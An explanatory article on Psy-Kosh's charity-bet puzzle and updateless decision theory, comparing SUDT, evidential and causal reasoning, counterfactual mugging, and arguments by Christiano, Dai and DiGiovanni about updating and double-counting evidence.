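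Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the last three rows to three ways of handling a predictable change of mind. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens but knows their song will make him want to jump into the sea. A naive chooser ignores this, stays unbound and drowns. A resolute chooser forms a plan and keeps it. A sophisticated chooser does not trust himself to keep a plan, so he has himself tied to the mast. Volunteering whenever the odds look good is naive, and naming one person in advance is resolute. Randomizing is sophisticated because each player allows for choices she cannot control. They concede the last comparison is imperfect because the players must predict one another's predictions, while Ulysses has only to predict his later self.

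They also relate the hats to strategic voting. The members of an expedition vote on whether a forest contains okapis, which are hard to spot but easy to recognize. Funding for a study depends on the majority vote. A member who saw nothing might still have reason to vote yes, because her vote matters only if the others are evenly divided, and in that case many of them have probably seen an okapi. If everyone reasoned this way, they would all vote yes even in a forest without okapis, so the solution is again to randomize. A decider in the charity bet who expects a unanimous "yea" cannot adjust her judgement in this way, because her vote matters however the coin landed.

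*Bets on hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2011) discusses a broader principle of "Group-Reflection". A person who knows what credence she will rationally hold tomorrow seems to have reason to adopt it today. An unrestricted version for groups would require the members to adopt now any credence that they know one of them will later hold. Bovens and Rabinowicz find this unrestricted principle highly counter-intuitive. Nobody could obey it in the charity bet, because the ten participants know beforehand that at least one of them will be 90% confident of tails and at least one other will be 90% confident of heads.

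Under the original rules, therefore, unanimous "yea" and unanimous "nay" are both stable. "Yea" comes first under the fourth premise, which ranks the two by the donation a decider expects after learning her role.

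## The case for updateless decision theory

Defenders of updateless decision theory (UDT) agree that Alice should be 90% confident of tails once she learns that she is a decider, but they think she should still use her original probabilities to choose. Wei Dai proposed the theory on LessWrong in 2009, and Benja Fallenstein later described a simpler version for puzzles of this kind, Simple Updateless Decision Theory (SUDT).

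### Adding up the worlds

To apply SUDT, one lists the possible worlds and gives each a prior probability, meaning the probability it had before anyone observed anything. One also lists the situations in which somebody may have to act. A policy assigns an action to each situation, and its value is

V(policy) = Σ P(w) × U(policy, w).

The sum runs over every possible world w. P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(policy, w) is how good the outcome in w would be if everyone followed the policy. The right policy is the one with the highest value. A policy can assign different actions to different observations, but observations never change P(w).

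The worlds of the charity bet are the twenty equally likely arrangements from earlier, ten with heads and ten with tails, so each has a prior probability of 1/20. Any of the ten participants might learn that she is a decider, so there are ten situations and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. A policy's value depends only on how many of the ten would say "yea":

| Participants who would say "yea" | Value of the policy |
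|---|---|
| None | $700 |
| One | $355 |
| Two to eight | $290, falling by $30 for each extra person to $110 |
| Nine | $130 |
| All ten | $550 |

The better policy is for every decider to answer "nay". This does not change Alice's credence in tails, which is still 90% because nine of the ten worlds in which she is a decider are tails worlds. She can still use that credence when she buys one of the separate coupons described earlier.

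An early critic on LessWrong called UDT a non-solution, saying it only turns the demand for consistency into a rule. cousin_it had asked where the calculation goes wrong, and UDT doesn't answer that because it bypasses the calculation. But UDT's sum over worlds does show why losses in worlds where Alice is not a decider can still matter to her choice, even though the updated calculation leaves them out.

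When Alice updates, she drops those worlds. This is usually harmless. Someone who sees rain can ignore the worlds with a clear sky, because what she does in the rain makes no difference there. But in the charity bet, if Alice's answer is sure to match the other deciders' answers, it also matches Bob's in the world where he is the sole decider. Over the ten worlds she has dropped, unanimous "yea" gains $300 once and loses $600 nine times compared with "nay", and her calculation leaves out that net loss of $5,100.

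So we can identify the step where the two calculations diverge. Whether Alice should care about worlds she now knows are not actual is a separate question.

### A million people and a biased coin

In Fallenstein's much more extreme version of the puzzle, a powerful being called Omega puts a million people, who all want the same thing, in separate rooms and tosses a coin with a 1/1000 chance of heads. Omega asks everyone to answer H or T if the coin lands heads, but asks only one person, chosen at random, if it lands tails. If the coin lands heads and everybody answers H, or if it lands tails and the one person answers T, Omega creates a benevolent AI that secures humanity's future. Otherwise it destroys the world.

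A person who hears the question was certain to hear it on heads and had a one-in-a-million chance on tails. The odds of heads are therefore

(0.001 × 1) : (0.999 × 0.000001),

or about 1000 to 1. If she expects the others to answer as she does, she concludes that H succeeds with a probability of about 0.999 and T with a probability of about 0.001. By the prior probabilities it is the other way round. A policy of H for everyone succeeds only on heads, with probability 0.001. If *n* people would answer T, and *n* is at least one, the group can succeed only on tails, with probability 0.999 × *n*/1,000,000. This is highest when all million would answer T, and it is then 0.999.

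If the coin lands heads once in a thousand runs, a group that always answers T saves the world in 999 runs and loses it in one. But Omega questions a million people in the losing run and only 999 in all the others combined, so nearly everyone who is questioned is right to think that T will fail.

### Paying for worlds that are not actual

Fallenstein called this problem the "probably counterfactual mugging", after a puzzle by Vladimir Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging*. In Nesov's puzzle, Omega is an honest and reliable predictor of people's choices. It tells you that it has tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and that it would like $100. Had the coin landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

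0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4950.

An updateless person pays even though paying gains them nothing after the toss. They learn about the game too late to arrange anything beforehand, and they will never meet Omega again.

Many people find this very hard to accept, but the charity bet is easier to accept. When Alice answers, there is still a 10% probability that the coin landed heads. If it did, she is the only decider and her "nay" saves the charity $600, whereas Nesov's payer is certain to get nothing back. The puzzle also has no predictor, so it doesn't rely on a popular reason for paying Omega, which is that you might be a simulation it is running to make its prediction. The people who would answer in the other worlds are Alice's fellow participants, who exist whichever way the coin lands.

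These differences make "nay" easier to accept but don't fully justify it. "Nay" is the better bet only when heads is at least one third likely, and here the chance is only 10%. The rest of the weight has to come from the nine heads worlds in which somebody else is the sole decider, and Alice has ruled those out as firmly as Nesov's payer has ruled out heads. Anyone who says "nay" purely on updateless grounds is giving weight to worlds that are not actual, just as the payer does.

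Fallenstein tried to justify this by treating a person's reasoning as a computation, which exists as a mathematical object whether or not anyone carries it out. On this view, Alice cannot assume in her reasoning that anyone is actually carrying it out. If Bob is the sole decider, nobody carries out Alice's reasoning as a decider, but Bob goes through the same steps and reaches the same answer, so the conclusion matters in that world too. The argument is hard to accept because Alice is awake and thinking in her room, and most people in her position would reject a decision theory before they doubted their own existence.

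### Whether an agreement is enough

The ten participants can agree on "nay" beforehand, which Nesov's payer cannot do. This raises the objection that making a plan and keeping to it, as in resolute choice, already gives the right answer without a new theory of rationality.

Philosophers distinguish deciding from binding oneself. Wolfgang Schwarz explains that someone who binds herself in effect turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making any decision. Conventional decision theorists can recommend this whenever it is possible. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* extends the idea to a single general commitment to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied argues that a person who makes this commitment will act as functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, recommends,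 without having to believe that each act is rational when the time comes.

That last difference shows up in a case that Schmied adapts from the philosopher Will MacAskill. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times has put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected you to take the right-hand one, and has left the box empty otherwise. If you take the right-hand box, you have to spend a few hours cleaning. You can see the bomb. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box and burn to death, because people with that policy almost always find the box empty. Schmied reports that this kind of recommendation is called "insane" by Schwarz, who refereed a paper on the theory and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A commitment theorist can say that committing was wise but the act itself is irrational. Schmied observes elsewhere that defenders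 of UDT make the much stranger claim that the act is correct. Schmied thinks they are right but have not properly explained why.

In the charity bet, whether a bare agreement is enough depends on how Alice reasons. If she is a causal decision theorist and expects the others to keep the agreement, she does best by keeping it too, so she needs neither a binding device nor UDT. If she is an evidential decision theorist who is sure that all the answers match, she treats breaking the agreement herself as evidence that everyone would break it. She then compares $910 with $700 again, and breaks the agreement unless something prevents her. UDT is therefore more useful to her than to the causal decision theorist.

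Updateless decision theory also applies when the deciders have not met to agree on a policy. If the experimenter explained the rules only after sending them to their rooms, they would have no agreement to keep, but "nay" would still be the policy with the highest prior expected value.

### When separate people share a policy

The table above compares policies for the whole group, although Alice controls only one answer. Fallenstein's justification was that people with the same goals can use SUDT to find a sensible policy for all of them. That is reasonable advice for a group planning together, but it is less clear what it implies for one person deciding alone.

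If Alice uses the prior probabilities but holds the other nine people's policies fixed, she still faces the two equilibria described earlier, and a group whose members expect one another to say "yea" will keep saying it. The same can happen with the million people. If all the others would answer H, one person who switches to T reduces the chance of success from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Ignoring the update helps people leave the worse equilibrium only if their answers are linked.

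UDT's proponents acknowledged early on that its treatment of games with several players was an open problem, because the theory did not explain how one agent's reasoning is correlated with another's. Dai later listed the human case among the remaining difficulties. An AI that knows its own source code could in principle use mathematics to work out how its reasoning is correlated with that of others, but people have no such description of themselves.

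Even people who reason identically may need to talk to settle on a plan. In the variant where one "yea" commits the whole group, the best plan is for a single named person to say "yea" if she is a decider. There are ten such plans, all equally good, and SUDT gives no reason to prefer one of them. The original bet doesn't have this problem because it has only one best plan.

### Counting the evidence twice

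An evidential decision theorist may assume that the answers are firmly linked. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that if she does, she should not update before calculating expected values, because updating would count the same evidence twice.

Christiano's example is a bet on a mathematical statement that you consider 50% likely to be true. You check it on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time at random, and the calculator shows "true". Somebody offers you a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1000 if it is false, so you need to be about 99.9% confident to accept. With 99% confidence you should refuse. Now suppose that the universe is so large that it contains *N* copies of you in the same position, and that you care about the total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99*N* copies saw "true" and will bet as you do. If it is false, only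 0.01*N* did. An evidential reasoner who has already updated gets

0.99 × $0.99*N* − 0.01 × $1000 × 0.01*N* ≈ +$0.88*N*,

and accepts. The calculator's reliability has raised her confidence to 99%, and it has then entered again through the number of copies who bet with her. She acts as if the statement were about 99.99% likely. With the original 50% she would get 0.5 × $0.99*N* − 0.5 × $10*N* ≈ −$4.51*N*, and refuse.

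The coupons from the earlier discussion, which pay the charity $1 each on tails and are worth buying below 90 cents, bring out the same error among the deciders. An evidential decider who has updated and who counts nine linked purchases on tails expects a profit of

0.9 × 9(1 − x) − 0.1x = 8.1 − 8.2x

at a price of $x, and will pay almost 99 cents. If she leaves tails at 50%, the number of purchases does the work of the update and she stops at 90 cents. The same procedure values a unanimous "yea" at $550 and so leads to "nay" in the original bet. For Christiano, then, updating describes something that happens inside the calculation, and the 90% is a result of it. Fallenstein treated the 90% as a correct belief that should stay out of the calculation. The two views lead to the same choices.

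Some commenters suggested the less radical fix of also counting the copies whose calculators showed "false". If they bet on what they saw, just as you do, then 99% of all the copies win and 1% lose whether the statement is true or false, so the number of winners no longer carries information and the evidential reasoner can update safely. This doesn't work for the charity bet, because the people with the opposite evidence are the non-deciders.

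### Selfish values

Christiano's argument assumes that you care equally about all your copies. Dai has doubted whether UDT can accommodate anyone who doesn't. If an ordinary selfish person were copied, each copy would care more about itself than about the other, but a policy that the person chooses before the copying gives neither copy priority.

Christiano describes a button that costs copy A $1 and gives copy B $2 if A presses it. Copies who don't know which they are will press it, but a selfish A who has seen a letter A on the wall will not. Christiano suggests that being updateless here is largely a matter of what one values, and that both copies would have had reason to promise to look after each other.

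A commenter on Fallenstein's proposal pointed out that SUDT gives the updated answer if people care only about worlds they occupy. If Alice cared about the donation only when she was a decider, she would value "yea" at $455 and "nay" at $350, which are the updated figures multiplied by her one-half chance of becoming a decider. Fallenstein replied that a decision theory takes people's goals as given. That is a good answer for the charity bet, since under its rules non-deciders care about the donation as much as deciders do. But in the green rooms, where each copy wins or loses its own money, the result depends on Yudkowsky's assumption that the copies care about one another.

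### Updating and accepting the loss

Some evidential decision theorists update, say "yea", and see nothing to correct. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this position. If Alice can bind herself before the toss, she should commit to "nay", because that is the best act available to her then. If she has not bound herself, she chooses after the news, and she should ask how likely each world is and what her choice would bring about in it, including through people who choose as she does. These are separate questions, and DiGiovanni sees no principled objection to letting the number of deciders affect both. On this view, the worlds in which "yea" would have lost more do not exist, so its poor average from a standpoint she no longer occupies is no evidence of a mistake.

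DiGiovanni also objects to choosing beliefs because they lead to good bets. Armstrong's equivalence suggests that if we chose beliefs this way, a causal reasoner would have to update where an evidential reasoner must not. The same evidence would then support different beliefs depending on a person's decision theory, or even on how selfish they were. This is a strong objection to the view that Alice should not be 90% confident, but it has little force against SUDT, which leaves her confidence at 90%.

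DiGiovanni argues that rejecting only anthropic updates does not solve the problem. A coin toss decides whether one of ten people, chosen at random, gets a red jacket (heads) or all ten do (tails). Everyone in red may accept a deal that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails. Someone who sees that she has a red jacket but keeps tails at 50% will weigh one gain against the losses of everyone whose choice follows hers. If her accepting brings about only five acceptances on tails, she will take the deal once C exceeds 4. Calculated before the toss, however, the deal loses money on average for any C below 9. Keeping the old credence therefore corrects the double count only if everyone's choice follows hers. A policy chosen by SUDT avoids the error because the group's expected total is negative for every C below 9, no matter how many of the ten would accept.

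DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, challenges the use of such puzzles more generally. On this view, a strong feeling that one ought to say "nay" is a verdict that needs reasons behind it, so adopting UDT because it delivers "nay" would be reasoning backwards. DiGiovanni is also wary of arguments from exploitation, which show that a pattern of choices leaves the agent worse off without showing what is wrong with any single choice. DiGiovanni prefers adding commitments to a theory to replacing it.

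The charity bet gives a reason for updatelessness beyond intuition. Suppose ten people reason as DiGiovanni recommends, are sure that their answers match, and learn the rules only after the toss. The charity will then receive $150 less on average than if they had been updateless. DiGiovanni can consistently reply that this average is calculated from the standpoint before the toss, and so doesn't settle what they should choose afterwards. That reply is hard to refute without assuming that the earlier standpoint should determine the later choice, but it means accepting a predictable loss to the charity, whose income is the only thing the participants care about.

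In a discussion of the 2024 essay, Dai argued that agents able to modify themselves would usually choose to become updateless, so most later agents would not update. Dai thought it would be odd if almost nobody did what was philosophically correct. DiGiovanni answered that those agents would be keeping commitments he had never made. Dai then asked which probabilities a person should go back to. If you resolve today to act on today's probabilities, you might equally act as though you had made the same resolution at fifteen, when you knew much less.

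The choice of prior matters in Nesov's puzzle too. If another being might appear instead of Omega and give $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega, paying is the best policy only if the chance of meeting that being is below about 33%. The story gives no way to determine that chance.

Critics see a greater danger in bargaining. An agent that commits to a policy early, so that rivals can't exploit its later reactions, may know too little to choose well, and two such agents may both commit to aggression and end up in a conflict neither wanted. Yudkowsky objected that UDT never requires anyone to avoid information, since an updateless agent responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. The critics replied that the earlier self must still decide how much to let later information guide its actions, and that agents with different priors may decide differently.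 The ten participants in Psy-Kosh's problem don't face that difficulty, because the rules give them all the same fair coin and selection method.
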